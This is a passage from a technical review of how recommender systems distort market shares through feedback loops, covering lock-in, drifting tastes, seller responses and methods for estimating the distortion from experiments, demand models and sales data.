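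Gelastopoulos and colleagues estimated M for the taste and trivia questions by comparing people's choices when an option had 40 to 50 percent support with their choices when it had 50 to 60 percent. For the political statements, they measured how much the gap between the two parties' rates of agreement changed depending on which party was ahead, and took half of that change as M. They estimated d from the control groups, whose members chose alone. They counted a question as locked in if the less attractive option had a majority at the end of at least one run.

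| | Questions with lock-in | Individual runs with lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| M greater than d | 28 of 29 | 103 of 280 |
| M not greater than d | 5 of 26 | 8 of 249 |

The theory guarantees only that lock-in is possible when M is greater than d. A smooth but steep response could also produce lock-in, but in these experiments lock-in was rare when M was not greater than d. The value of d alone explained the results less well, mainly for questions where d was between 0.2 and 0.35. In that range, some less attractive options locked in and others did not, depending on the size of the jump.

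The 28-out-of-29 match between theory and data is less impressive than it looks, for three reasons. The main analysis uses the same runs to estimate the jump and to identify lock-in, and there was too little data for a thorough test on separate runs. In the trivia experiment, the runs that counted had only 100 participants each, so some of the majorities might have reversed later. And many cases of lock-in come from the political experiment, whose design made a jump inevitable because participants saw only which party was ahead, so a lead of one percentage point had to have the same effect as a lead of forty.

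This last point helps predict how a shop's display will affect buyers. Van de Rijt's participants saw exact counts, and for matters of taste they responded only modestly to a narrow majority. For four of the seven questions, the probability of choosing an option rose by between 0.055 and 0.17 as its share of earlier choices passed one half. Even with a jump of 0.17, the less attractive option can lock in only if people would choose it at least 41.5 percent of the time when the counts are tied. Jumps were largest for geometry questions, where people who did not know the answer had good reason to follow others. Buyers may likewise follow others more when a product's quality is hard to judge, as with a supplement or a power tool, than when the choice is a matter of taste.

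A bestseller badge or a sorted list can make a product's sales jump in a way that taste alone would not. This could explain much of what happened in MusicLab. The independent group's Gini coefficient of 0.19 means that many songs had similar preference shares, so a single download could move one song above another in the sorted column. Songs of middling appeal could finish almost anywhere, while the best were too far ahead of the worst to change places. Gelastopoulos and colleagues note, however, that no general mathematical theory yet covers more than two options when both rank and exact counts affect choices. Germano and colleagues' experiment with pictures of cats and dogs shows how much the order of a list can matter even when people have clear preferences.

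### AI agents as buyers

When people delegate their shopping to an AI agent, the agent's reaction to a display replaces their own, and reliance approaches 1. Allouah and colleagues also randomly varied where products appeared on the page and which ones carried a badge in the mock shop where they compared AI models' choices of fitness watch. Platform endorsements made the agents more likely to choose a product, and "sponsored" tags made them less likely to. Position also affected their choices, but different models favoured different columns.

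In these experiments, no agent's purchase affected what the next agent saw, so a shift in market share could not build on itself. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one watch 45 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 picked it about 25 percent of the time. If half of all buyers used each model, the watch's share would be about 35 percent and would stay there until the models or the page changed. The agents also spent no real money and had no users whose tastes they could follow.

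To let agents' purchases influence later ones, an experiment would have to award the badges based on the agents' own purchases, in several parallel shops, with a group of agents that see no badges as the baseline. Research on opinions suggests that agents would respond to such badges. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports on a study in which AI agents formed a consensus by adopting the popular view without being told to, and on two follow-ups in which models conformed to incorrect answers.

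The outcome would then depend heavily on how strongly agents react when a product takes the lead. Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that when M is above 0.5, lock-in is possible whatever the difference in quality. In the experiments they analysed, human participants never reacted that strongly. Agents that buy the bestseller whenever they have no other instructions would have an M of 1, and whichever of two products sold first would get every later sale.

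## Where the preference-only benchmark breaks down

MusicLab held tastes, knowledge of the products and prices nearly constant by using short visits and a single menu of free songs. A shop that runs a recommender for years cannot do that. Its customers may come to like whatever it shows them, they know only part of its catalogue, and its sellers adjust their prices and products.

### When tastes follow purchases

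Suppose that coffee drinkers' tastes move part of the way towards what they buy. When A's share is x, customers who choose by taste now pick A with probability

(1 − k)s₀ + kx,

where k is the weight of current consumption. At k = 0, tastes are fixed, and at k = 1, nothing remains of the original taste. Putting this probability into the coffee-shop equation in place of s₀ gives

x = (1 − α)[(1 − k)s₀ + kx] + αg(x).

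Moving the terms in x to the left and dividing by 1 − k + αk turns this into

x = (1 − α*)s₀ + α*g(x), with α* = α / (1 − k + αk).

This is the original equation with a higher reliance. A market with α = 0.2 and k = 0.5 settles at the same share as one with fixed tastes and a reliance of 0.33.

Drift in tastes magnifies any favouritism in the recommendation rule, but it does not distort shares by itself. If the screen recommends in proportion to sales, the long-run share is still s₀ for any k below 1. At α = 0.2 and k = 0.5, lock-in between two products requires a popularity exponent above 3, compared with above 5 when tastes are fixed. Under the leader rule, either coffee can win if A's preference share is between 0.25 and 0.75, compared with 0.375 to 0.625 when tastes are fixed.

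The effective reliance α* gives the right long-run shares but understates how long they take to emerge. Under proportional recommendation, an early lead shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1−α)(1−k)) after n purchases. At α = 0.2, reducing the lead to a tenth of its size takes 18 times as many purchases with fixed tastes and about 316 times as many with k = 0.5.

Drift can also explain why electrical outlets lost more sales in Barlacchi and colleagues' Amazon simulation than fixed tastes would normally allow. If outlets had their preference share at an adoption rate of 0.2, a k of about 0.37 would be enough for their fall at 0.8.

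### Do tastes settle or run away?

In the formula above, the original taste always keeps some weight, and Rossi and colleagues assume the same about a single reader of a news site. The reader's opinion is a number between −1 and +1, and each article takes the position −1 or +1. After each headline, the new opinion is a weighted average of the original opinion o₀, the current opinion and the article's position, with weights w₀, w₁ and w₂. A reader with an opinion of 0.30 clicks on 65 percent of the +1 articles they see and 35 percent of the −1 articles. With probability 1 − ε, the site shows an article from the side with the higher click rate so far, and otherwise it shows one from the opposite side.

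If one side stays ahead, the reader's expected opinion settles at

(1 − k)o₀ ± k(1 − 2ε), with k = w₂ / (w₀ + w₂).

The direction of the shift depends on which side leads. With weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, k is one third. At ε = 0.05, a reader who starts at 0.30 ends at 0.50 if the +1 side leads and at −0.10 if the −1 side does. Either side can stay ahead if the reader's starting opinion, o₀, is between −0.45 and 0.45. Rossi and colleagues derive this condition from expected values, and it closely matches their simulations.

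The reader's clicks change far more than the opinion does, because the site chooses every headline. If the site showed both sides equally often and the opinion stayed at 0.30, +1 articles would get 65 percent of the clicks. In the two long-run outcomes, those articles get 98 percent or 4 percent, for a Δ of 1.5 or 0.06.

Recommending at random more often reduces the shift but can also reduce the site's clicks. Raising ε to 0.25 rules out the −1 outcome for this reader, whose opinion then settles at 0.37, with a click rate of 59 percent. At ε = 0.05, the click rate is 72.5 percent in the +1 outcome but only 54.5 percent in the −1 outcome, so the site gets fewer clicks when its recommendations settle on the side the reader originally liked less.

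Without the pull of an original opinion, tastes can run away. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, study a user's interest in an item that a site keeps showing. In their simplest version, each showing changes the interest from μ to (1 + c)μ + b. The outcome depends on c:

- between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/c;
- above 0, it moves away from that value exponentially;
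- below −2, it swings from one side to the other, further each time.

If Rossi's reader is shown only one side, c = w₁ − 1 = −0.3, so the reader's interest settles. More generally, interest settles if each showing brings any two starting levels closer together.

Jiang and colleagues also allow for random reactions. They call interest weakly degenerate if its distance from the starting point eventually exceeds every limit, even if it keeps coming back. This requires little more than some chance of a rise whenever interest is above a certain level and some chance of a fall whenever it is below. Even a taste that normally returns to its starting point can meet this condition, because a rare run of changes in the same direction can carry it any distance. Strong degeneracy, in which interest leaves and never returns, is more worrying. They prove that it occurs if each change is also limited in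 size and strong likes and dislikes both tend to grow by at least a fixed amount per showing. Whether real tastes behave like this depends on whether people become keener on what they see often or tire of it.

In one set of simulations, a click changed the user's interest in an item by a small step, and ignoring the item changed it equally in the opposite direction. With 100 items and five shown at a time, every recommender except a random one soon concentrated on about five items. Adding a little noise to a recommender that knew the user's exact interests made this worse, because the noise helped it find the items whose appeal grew fastest. The best remedy was to combine random exploration with a catalogue that grows at least in proportion to time, so the site doesn't have to keep showing any one item forever.

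*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) criticises this model for treating items as unrelated and not specifying how the system picks them. It instead studies matrix factorisation, with fixed numbers for each item and changing numbers for the user. A positive score means the system expects the user to like an item more often than not. In the paper's model, users like items with positive scores slightly more than the system predicts, and items with negative scores slightly less.

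Each time the system corrects its prediction, the user's true taste is again a little more extreme than predicted. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that equilibrium is possible only if the user is indifferent to everything, and that any other user's numbers grow with every expected update. The proof needs items varied enough to cover every dimension of taste. It also depends heavily on the assumption that users' tastes are always more extreme than the prediction, however extreme the prediction becomes.

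The true chance of a like can be only slightly higher than the system predicts, though. For a user of medium sensitivity, the gap is largest at moderate scores, where the system might predict 67 percent and the true chance is 83 percent. When the system predicts 88.1 percent, the true chance is about 88.6 percent. Tastes in this model never completely stop changing, but they change slowly once they are strong.

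### Original or current preferences

If tastes drift, s₀ could mean people's preferences before the recommender or their preferences now. The table shows both choices for a coffee with an original preference share of 0.60, a reliance of 0.2 and a screen that always shows the leader. Each cell gives the figure for a market where the coffee leads, then for one where it trails.

| Weight k | Effective reliance α* | Long-run share | Δ, original taste | Δ, current taste |
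|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.68 or 0.48 | 1.13 or 0.80 | 1.13 or 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.73 or 0.40 | 1.22 or 0.67 | 1.10 or 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.82 or 0.27 | 1.37 or 0.44 | 1.06 or 0.80 |

At k = 0.8, the trailing coffee has lost more than half its original share, but the loss would appear to be only a fifth if measured against a survey of current tastes. That measurement leaves out the share lost because people stopped wanting the coffee. To measure the recommender's whole effect, s₀ should therefore be the share that buyers' tastes would have produced if the recommender had never existed.

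In the simple formula, the tastes buyers would have without a recommender are their original tastes, because the share stays at s₀. In other models, tastes would have changed anyway. In Rossi and colleagues' model, the reader's opinion drifts from 0.30 to 0.20 when the site shows both sides equally often, so they measure the opinion shift from 0.20. Comparing purchases with current tastes shows only whether people are now buying what they now like.

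### Products that buyers do not know

Customers can't choose a product they haven't heard of, even if they would like it. Suppose that 20 percent of customers have heard of coffee C, and that those who have pick it half the time. Its share is 0.10 without a recommender, but would be 0.50 if all buyers were fully informed. If a recommender raises the proportion who know about C to 60 percent, its share rises to 0.30. Δ is then 3 measured against C's share without the recommender, but 0.6 measured against its share among fully informed buyers.

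A recommender can also push a product's share above its informed share. If every customer knows C, and a fifth of purchases go to C merely because the screen shows it, C's share is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 = 0.60. Its informed share is 0.50, so Δ is 1.2.

Fleder and Hosanagar separate these two effects in their simulated market, where buyers know only some of the products. When a recommendation only informs buyers, they find products closer to their tastes and the shop sells more. The filter that discounts popular products makes both gains larger and lowers the Gini coefficient by 1.4 percent.

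A recommendation can also make a product more tempting, an effect called salience. Recommendations still improve matches when salience is low, but when it is high, the shop sells even more and buyers end up with products further from their tastes. For example, without a recommendation, a buyer almost never picks the product ranked 13th of 50 for their taste. With one, the chance is still below 1 percent at a salience of 5, the simulation's main setting, but it rises to 15 percent at a salience of 10 and 48 percent at 15.

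Informed preferences are hard to observe. In the example, the customers who already know C may know it because it suits them. If so, the rest would choose it less than half the time. Calzolari and colleagues also point out that people faced with hundreds of millions of products would not know their own tastes for most of them, even if they knew the products existed.

Calvano and colleagues compare the recommender with costly search rather than with full information. The recommender raises buyers' expected utility by up to 6 percent, because it saves them effort and leads them to products they might never have found. A shift in market shares relative to the costly-search baseline can be a correction, a distortion or both.

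### How sellers respond

So far, the products and their prices have been the same with and without the recommender. Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani (2023), in *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms*, consider how sellers would react to recommenders with built-in biases. They argue from first principles, without a formal model. They assume that the platform wants to serve its users, who have stable preferences but know too little about the products.

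Fletcher and colleagues identify four biases in recommender systems. Popularity bias gives well-known products more recommendations than users' preferences justify. Incumbency bias favours established products because the system has more data on them. With homogeneity bias, the system shows a person too many items like those they have already consumed, and with conformity bias, it shows similar people the same things. Fletcher and colleagues expect these biases to raise barriers to entry, concentration and prices, and to reduce variety and innovation.

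Entry can change Δ drastically. Suppose a new coffee has a preference share of 0.10 and the reliance is 0.2. The screen never shows the coffee because it has no sales record, but customers who choose by taste give it 8 percent of the market, so its Δ is 0.8. If the maker needs 9 percent to cover its costs, it leaves, and Δ falls to 0. The general limit on losses therefore fails when sellers can quit. The harm is also easy to overlook, because a later study of the catalogue would not include the coffee.

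Two economic models give different results for prices, mainly because they cover different kinds of recommendation. In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, where the system chooses among competing products, prices rise by up to 16 percent. Recommendations can weaken competition partly because buyers who start with a well-chosen suggestion search less and compare fewer products.

In *Entry Into Two-Sided Markets Shaped By Platform-Guided Search*, Lee and Musolff (2023) find the opposite for Amazon's Buybox, the purchase button Amazon assigns to one of several sellers of the same product. In their model, buyers consider either every offer or only the recommended one, and sellers decide whether to enter and what to charge. They fit the model to data on about 50,000 products and estimate that 34 percent of buyers consider only the recommended offer.

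Amazon's algorithm strongly favours low prices, so sellers compete hard for the buy button. With recommendations, a 1 percent price increase reduces a seller's sales by about 11 percent, compared with 8 percent without them. The lowest price for a product falls by an average of 28 percent of the manufacturer's suggested price. The recommendations also keep out 4.4 sellers per product, mostly those with higher costs. Since these sellers would have offered the same item, buyers lose little variety. The result does not apply to a system that chooses between different products and gives less weight to price.

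Price changes can also hide a distortion. Suppose the screen always recommends a coffee with a preference share of 0.50. At a reliance of 0.2 and unchanged prices, its share would be 0.60. If its maker uses this advantage to raise the price, and only 40 percent of customers would now choose the coffee by preference, its share is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 = 0.52. Measured against preferences at the old price, Δ is 1.04, which looks harmless but combines the effects of the recommender and the price increase. Measured against preferences at the new price, Δ is 1.30, which is the recommender's effect at current prices.

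Restricting the recommender does not necessarily help buyers. Calvano and colleagues find that as the system gets more data, consumer welfare first rises because matches improve, then falls when higher prices outweigh that gain. But forcing the platform to recommend the same products to everyone also leaves buyers worse off, because the harm from poorer matches exceeds the savings from lower prices. If a platform favours certain products for its own profit, the prices of those products tend to fall, which offsets part of the harm.

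Simulations and fitted models can only predict these reactions. *Platform Recommendation Algorithms, Niche Market Entry, and Quality Competition* (Cai, Han and Gu, 2025) uses the UK's regulation of Amazon's algorithm as a natural experiment to study variety, quality, prices and purchases in niche markets.

### When a Δ other than 1 means harm

The case for harm to buyers is strongest when they know the products, when tastes and prices are stable, and when a product gains share because it had an early lead or the platform favours it. If coffee A falls from 60 to 45 percent of the market under those conditions, at least 15 percent of purchases went to a coffee the buyer would not otherwise have chosen. Some of those buyers may still be content. Fleder and Hosanagar note that taking a recommendation saves time, and that people may enjoy a film more when their friends have seen it too. In their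 simulation, the recommender makes buyers better off at every level of salience if salience itself counts as a benefit to them.

Recommender systems can hurt sellers without hurting buyers. In the earlier example of a hundred equally liked products, one product ended with about 17 percent of the market. If every buyer is indifferent between the hundred, no buyer gets a worse product, but the other ninety-nine sellers lose about a sixth of their sales. That loss may be reason enough for a competition authority to act.

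When buyers start out poorly informed, a Δ far from 1 relative to sales without the recommender is weak evidence of harm. The better test is whether the product's share has moved towards or away from what informed buyers would choose. For example, a niche coffee may have a Δ of 3 because more of the people it suits now know about it.

Conversely, a Δ of 1 does not rule out harm. When two buyers with opposite tastes copy each other, the product's total share stays the same, but both buy more of what they like less. If every seller raises prices by 16 percent, buyers pay more, but market shares may not change.

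Changed tastes are the hardest case, because a person who has learned to love jazz through recommendations has arguably lost nothing. Clicks are an unreliable guide to whether people are better off. Kalimeris and colleagues tested this on Facebook users for whom more than 25 percent of the videos recommended over a week had probable borderline nudity. For a random half of these users, about 37,000 people, the system cut the scores of such videos to a tenth for three weeks. They saw less of that content, and their overall interaction with videos rose by up to 2 percent. The system had apparently been showing them too much of it even for its own goal of engagement. The experiment did not measure whether their tastes had changed or whether they were happier with what they watched.

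## Estimating the distortion on a working platform

A working platform's sales record comes from customers who have already seen recommendations, so it does not measure a product's preference share. Suppose coffee A holds a steady 70 percent of a shop's sales. A could have a preference share of 0.70, with a screen that recommends in proportion to sales. It could also have a preference share of 0.60, with a reliance of 0.25 and a screen that always shows the leader. The sales totals are the same in both cases, but A's Δ is 1 in the first and 1.17 in the second.

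An analyst needs more than sales totals to tell such cases apart. The analyst can withhold recommendations from some customers, estimate how many purchases recommendations cause, fit a model of demand, or work backwards from the data under strong assumptions.

### Withholding recommendations at random

A platform can estimate s₀ from a randomly assigned control group that sees no recommendations, as in MusicLab. The ratio of a product's shares in the two groups then estimates Δ.

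Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed an experiment of this kind on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers. It ran for two weeks in August 2013 and covered 82,290 products. On each product page, some visitors saw a panel of items that buyers of that product had also bought, others saw a panel of items that people had also viewed, and the control group saw no panel.

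| | No panel | Panel based on purchases | Panel based on views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 876,301 | 137,167 | 124,770 |
| Visitors who bought something | 1.46% | 1.47% | 1.52% |
| Items per buyer | 2.44 | 2.56 | 2.46 |
| Purchases per 1,000 visitors | 35.8 | 37.7 | 37.6 |

Both panels raised purchases per visitor by about 5 percent, and both made sales more concentrated. With the purchase-based panel, the Gini coefficient rose in 15 of the shop's 16 departments, and the rise was statistically significant in seven. In home and pet goods, it went from 0.68 to 0.80. Customers tended to try the same new categories as each other, even though individual customers did not consistently buy a narrower range of things.

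Niche products sold more with the panels and still lost market share, because popular products gained more.

The largest of the shop's several hundred subcategories had 2.2 percent of sales in the control group and 5.6 percent in the group with the purchase-based panel. These need not be the same subcategory. Among films, for example, action led in the control group and comedy led with the panel. But the subcategory that reached 5.6 percent with the panel had at most 2.2 percent in the control group, so the panel made its share at least 2.5 times as large, apart from sampling error. Lee and Hosanagar do not report this ratio for individual products, and there was too little data to estimate it for most of them, because the control group's 31,409 purchases were spread over 10,910 products, an average of fewer than three each.

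### Why a control group can miss the loop

The ratio between the two groups equals Δ only if the control group shows s₀ and the other group has reached s∞. Two weeks is a short time to reach s∞, and the feedback was also much weaker than it would be if everybody saw recommendations. The retailer's algorithm updated every three days using data from the whole website, and 77 percent of visitors saw no panel, so most of the new data came from people the panels had not influenced.

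In the coffee shop example, suppose A has a preference share of 0.60, with a reliance of 0.5 and a popularity exponent of 2. If all customers see the screen, A ends with 75 percent of sales and a Δ of 1.25. The table gives the long-run results of three experiments in which both groups' purchases go into one sales record.

| Design | A's share with the screen | A's share in the control group | Estimated Δ |
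|---|---|---|---|
| Screen for 12 percent of purchases | 0.652 | 0.600 | 1.09 |
| Screen for 95 percent of purchases | 0.743 | 0.600 | 1.24 |
| Same, but the control group still sees a popularity list and follows it on a fifth of purchases | 0.746 | 0.658 | 1.13 |

The first experiment detects barely a third of the distortion, however long it runs. The second gives a nearly correct estimate because almost all the data comes from customers who see the screen. In the third, the list uses the same rule and the same record as the screen, so the control group's purchases are also distorted.

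A small control group on a mature platform therefore gives a better estimate than a small trial of a new recommender, provided that the control group chooses by taste. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* describes an experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair with the favourable 95-to-5 split. But the 5 percent in the control group saw recommendations based on popularity, so the experiment compared two recommenders.

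Past recommendations can also change what people choose unprompted. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, a field experiment on podcasts at Spotify, reports signs that personalised recommendations affected listening in parts of the app that the experiment had not changed. A customer who stops receiving recommendations today may keep habits that last year's recommendations created. New customers are a cleaner control group because they have no such habits, although their tastes may differ from those of existing customers.

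A platform would have to keep a separate sales record for each group and train a separate recommender on it to capture the whole feedback loop between sales and recommendations. The parallel-market experiments similarly kept separate download counts for each group. Regional markets would be natural groups to use if their buyers' tastes are similar enough to compare.

### Estimating how many purchases recommendations cause

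An estimate of reliance limits how large or small Δ can be, but does not give its value. Sharma and colleagues estimated how many recommendation clicks on Amazon were causal, meaning the visitor would not have seen the page without the recommendation.

Suppose a book's page normally gets 50 visits a week and 6 clicks on the books recommended beside it. After the author appears on television, the page gets 550 visits and 21 clicks in a week, while direct traffic to the recommended books stays flat. The 500 extra visits brought 15 extra clicks, a causal rate of 3 percent. At that rate, the recommendations cause 1.5 clicks in a normal week of 50 visits, or a quarter of the usual 6.

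These numbers are invented, except for 3 percent and one quarter, which Sharma and colleagues found. They identified 4,774 surges, days on which a product had at least five times its usual traffic. In about 90 percent of these, direct traffic to the recommended products was steady enough to use.

Sharma and colleagues regard one quarter as an upper limit, because the calculation treats every ordinary visit as one that could lead to a causal click, and because people would search harder if Amazon removed all its recommendations at once. They compare their overall figure of 8 percent of visits with a randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site, where recommendations raised page views per user by 5 to 9 percent. Both figures concern page views, and the share of purchases could differ. The surges also involved unusually popular products, especially ebooks.

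Lee and Hosanagar's data gives a rough minimum for reliance on recommendations in purchases. The five largest subcategories together had 10.0 percent of sales in the control group and 14.5 percent in the group shown the purchase-based panel. By the general limit, a reliance of α can raise a share of s₀ by at most α(1 − s₀), so α was at least 0.045/0.90, or 5 percent, ignoring sampling error.

A newer estimate from Spotify looks very different. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) uses recommendations that Spotify withholds at random in routine testing. Simply subtracting the listening rate without a recommendation from the rate with one can understate the recommendation's effect, because Spotify counts plays for only minutes or hours after a recommendation but for two days after a withheld one. If 10 percent of people played an album in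 the short period and 12 percent in the long one, subtraction would make it look as if recommending the album put people off, when it had not.

Vlontzos and colleagues instead trained a model to predict both rates and stopped showing recommendations to people who would probably have played the item anyway. In a test on millions of Spotify users, this removed 7.1 percent of recommendations without a statistically significant change in listening to recommended content. They conclude that about 93 percent of Spotify's recommendations on this part of the app reach people who would not have found the content otherwise.

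That conclusion is too strong. The test shows only that 7 percent of recommendations were dispensable. The other 93 percent may not all have been needed, because the cut-offs came partly from a target for how many recommendations to remove. The 93 percent also cannot replace Amazon's 8 percent in the general limit, because it is a fraction of recommendations shown, many of which people ignore, whereas α is a fraction of purchases or plays.

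On a working platform, the analyst knows a product's current share x and wants s₀. If x has settled, turning the general limit around gives

(x − α)/(1 − α) ≤ s₀ ≤ x/(1 − α),

with zero as the lower end if x is below α. The table compares a reliance of 0.08 with 0.30, the figure from counting every recommendation click on Amazon as causal.

| Current share x | s₀ if α = 0.08 | Δ if α = 0.08 | s₀ if α = 0.30 | Δ if α = 0.30 |
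|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.457 to 0.543 | 0.92 to 1.10 | 0.286 to 0.714 | 0.70 to 1.75 |
| 0.30 | 0.239 to 0.326 | 0.92 to 1.25 | 0 to 0.429 | 0.70 or more |
| 0.05 | 0 to 0.054 | 0.92 or more | 0 to 0.071 | 0.70 or more |

A good estimate of reliance considerably narrows the range of possible Δ for a market leader, but it sets no upper limit on Δ for a product whose share is smaller than α, because the recommender could account for every sale.

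An average reliance can also mislead, as in the two-buyer market. An average of 0.08 might mean that a tenth of customers follow recommendations on 80 percent of their purchases and the rest never do. If only the customers who follow recommendations like a certain product, a recommender that never shows it could cut the product's Δ to 0.2, instead of the 0.92 calculated from the average.

### Fitting a model of demand

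An analyst can fit a demand model to records of what each customer saw and chose, and use it to estimate how much a recommendation adds to a product's appeal. The analyst can then set that addition to zero and recalculate each customer's choices.

Zielnicki and colleagues fitted such a model to 35 days of viewing by about 2 million American Netflix users in early 2025. Each day, a user in the model watches one of about 7,000 titles or nothing. The appeal that a recommendation adds to a title depends on how prominent the recommendation is.

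Netflix recommends titles to people who are already likely to watch them, so simply comparing users who were shown a title with users who weren't would overstate the bonus from being recommended. But Netflix also shows some titles partly at random to gather data. Zielnicki and colleagues therefore compare users who are alike in the data the system uses, and treat the remaining differences in what they were shown as random. If the system uses information about users that the model omits, the estimated bonus will include some viewing that is due to users' own tastes.

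A separate five-week experiment, with eight groups of about a million users each, provided a check on the model. Netflix showed each group one category of titles, such as films or scripted shows, more often and other titles less often. The model's predictions of where the viewing lost by those other titles would go had a correlation of 0.86 with where it went.

The estimate of Δ is sensitive to how much recommendations are thought to raise a title's weight. Suppose Netflix viewers choose between two titles, with weights of 3 for A and 2 for B, so A's preference share is 0.60. Suppose also that Netflix always recommends B, which triples B's weight to 6, roughly the effect Zielnicki and colleagues find from showing a title to an average user. A's share falls to 3/9, or 0.33, and its Δ is 0.56. An analyst who knows the size of this effect can divide B's weight by three and recover A's preference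 share of 0.60. An analyst who estimates that recommendations only double B's weight gets a preference share of 0.50 for A and a Δ of 0.67.

Zielnicki and colleagues simulated replacing Netflix's recommender system with random recommendations, a popularity list or an older algorithm, but did not simulate removing recommendations entirely. The replacements reduced the chance that a user watches anything by 16, 12 and 4 percent respectively. Random recommendation comes closest of the three to a preference-only market, because it favours no title over another. It lowered the concentration of viewing, measured by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, by only 2.5 percent, but the shares of individual titles could still have changed a lot.

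A deeper problem with using the model to estimate s₀ is that it calculates users' tastes from their viewing histories, which earlier recommendations helped to shape. Setting the bonus to zero therefore gives the share that current tastes would produce, and this share can hide much of the distortion if tastes follow purchases.

The analyst must also decide what buyers would know without the recommender. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2025) models a product's value to a buyer as a mixture of quality, which is the same for everyone, and personal fit. Suppose there are 100 products with unlimited stock. If buyers know neither quality nor fit, they can only choose at random, and the highest-quality product gets about 1 percent of sales. If a public ranking shows them only each product's quality, they all choose that product. If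 they know both quality and fit, that product's share depends on how much tastes differ. The same preferences can therefore produce very different shares depending on what buyers know, and an analyst may not be able to tell which baseline is right from the sales data of a platform that has always had a recommender.

Market share is a poor measure of a recommender's influence when stock is limited, as with concert seats or holiday flats. Besbes and colleagues also study a market with as many buyers as items, in which each item can sell only once. Every item sells regardless of what buyers know, so every Δ is 1. Public rankings still change who gets which item without raising buyers' average satisfaction, while personalised recommendations do raise it. A demand model for any shop also needs data on when products were out of stock.

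### Reversing the feedback in a table of ratings

Sinha and colleagues' method needs only one table of users' ratings, with no dates and no record of recommendations. They treat the table as the sum of true ratings and ratings the recommender added. In their model, the added ratings come from a filter that recommends items similar to those a user has already rated, and users accept each recommendation with probability p.

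Each round of recommendations builds on the previous one, which gives a series much like the chains of copying in the network model:

R_obs = R_true (I + pS + p²S² + p³S³ + …).

Here R_obs and R_true are the observed and true tables after rescaling, and S measures how similar the items' true ratings are. To solve for R_true, Sinha and colleagues use the singular value decomposition, which splits a table into separate patterns, such as a shared liking for science fiction, and gives each a strength σ. The feedback leaves the patterns themselves alone and changes only their strengths, so that

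σ_obs = σ_true / (1 − pσ_true²).

This is a quadratic equation for σ_true. With p = 1, an observed strength of 2 comes from a true strength of 0.78, and an observed strength of 0.5 comes from 0.41. The method therefore shrinks strong patterns much more than weak ones, on the assumption that the recommender has amplified the strong ones.

The estimate assumes that the recommender works by item similarity, that users accept recommendations at random, and that a single constant p describes all rounds. It also assumes that the feedback is weak enough for the series to converge, and that each user's average rating and each item's norm (a measure of the overall size of its ratings) are about the same with and without the recommender.

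The method cannot calculate Δ because it assumes that item norms stay fixed. An item's norm grows with the number and strength of its ratings, so holding it fixed largely removes the change in popularity that Δ measures. The method can suggest which ratings the recommender influenced, but it cannot recover a product's preference share.

Sinha and colleagues' method identified recommended items well in tests on artificial data. They then scored real datasets by the fraction of ratings that seemed to show a recommender's influence.

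| Dataset | Score |
|---|---|
| Jester, jokes with no recommender | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| MusicLab, grid | 0.11 |
| MusicLab, sorted column | 0.15 |
| Netflix | 0.27 |
| MovieLens, three versions | 0.28 to 0.38 |

The order is plausible, and the score rises with each larger version of the MovieLens data. But sites for rating beer and wine scored between 0.15 and 0.22, compared with 0.12 for fine foods. Sinha and colleagues suspect that this is because many drinkers judge certain features alike, such as the age of a wine. If so, a high score can result from shared taste rather than the influence of a recommender.

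### Reading the response from a share's path

The history of a single product's share contains information that a snapshot lacks. Let g̃(x) be the overall probability that the next purchase is the product when its share is x. In the coffee shop, this is (1 − α)s₀ + αg(x), which combines taste and recommendation. After t purchases, the product has sold xt units. The rate at which xt grows is the chance that the next purchase is the product, so

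g̃(x) = x + t·dx/dt.

Franchini derives the same formula for urns. Suppose A has 50 percent of the first 1,000 purchases and 52 percent of the first 1,200. At the midpoint, x is 0.51, t is 1,100 and dx/dt is 0.02/200, which gives

g̃(0.51) ≈ 0.51 + 1,100 × 0.0001 = 0.62.

A direct count gives the same answer. A's sales rose from 500 to 624, so A accounted for 124 of the 200 new sales, or 62 percent. The formula amounts to plotting a product's share of new sales against its share of all sales so far. The share can settle where the plot crosses the diagonal, which is where the two shares are equal.

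Chance makes this plot very noisy. With 200 purchases, the standard error of the 62 percent is 3.4 percentage points. Reducing it to half a point would take about 9,400 purchases. A's total share would move a long way over that many purchases, which would blur the curve. The slope is even harder to estimate. With 200 purchases at each of two shares five points apart, its standard error is about 1, which is too large to distinguish a stable crossing from an unstable one.

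As Franchini notes, the method also recovers the curve only at shares the product has had. A product whose share has settled at x gives a single point, g̃(x) = x, which many different recommendation rules could produce. Prices, seasons and updates to the algorithm can shift the curve while the analyst is tracing it.

Even a perfect curve would not separate taste from recommendation. For that, the analyst also needs the reliance and a log of what the screen showed:

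s₀ = (g̃ − αg)/(1 − α).

If the screen showed A 70 percent of the time and α is 0.2, A's preference share is (0.62 − 0.14)/0.8 = 0.60. If α is 0.5, the preference share is 0.54. Dividing by 1 − α also magnifies errors, so when α is 0.9, a one-point error in g̃ becomes a ten-point error in s₀.

### What an auditor would need

An outside auditor could not calculate Δ for one product from public sales figures. The platform would have to supply the following.

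| Data | Purpose |
|---|---|
| All purchases of the product and its rivals, with dates and anonymous customer numbers | To calculate the current share and check whether it has settled |
| Purchases by a random group of customers who see no recommendations, bestseller lists or popularity counts | To estimate s₀ |
| Every recommendation shown, including ignored ones, with its position and the probability that the system would choose it | To estimate reliance and the response function |
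| The data used to train the recommender, and the date of each update | To check how much of the feedback loop the comparison includes |
| Prices, stock levels and advertising | To avoid attributing their effects to the recommender |
| Choices by new customers, or records from before the recommender | To detect changes in taste |

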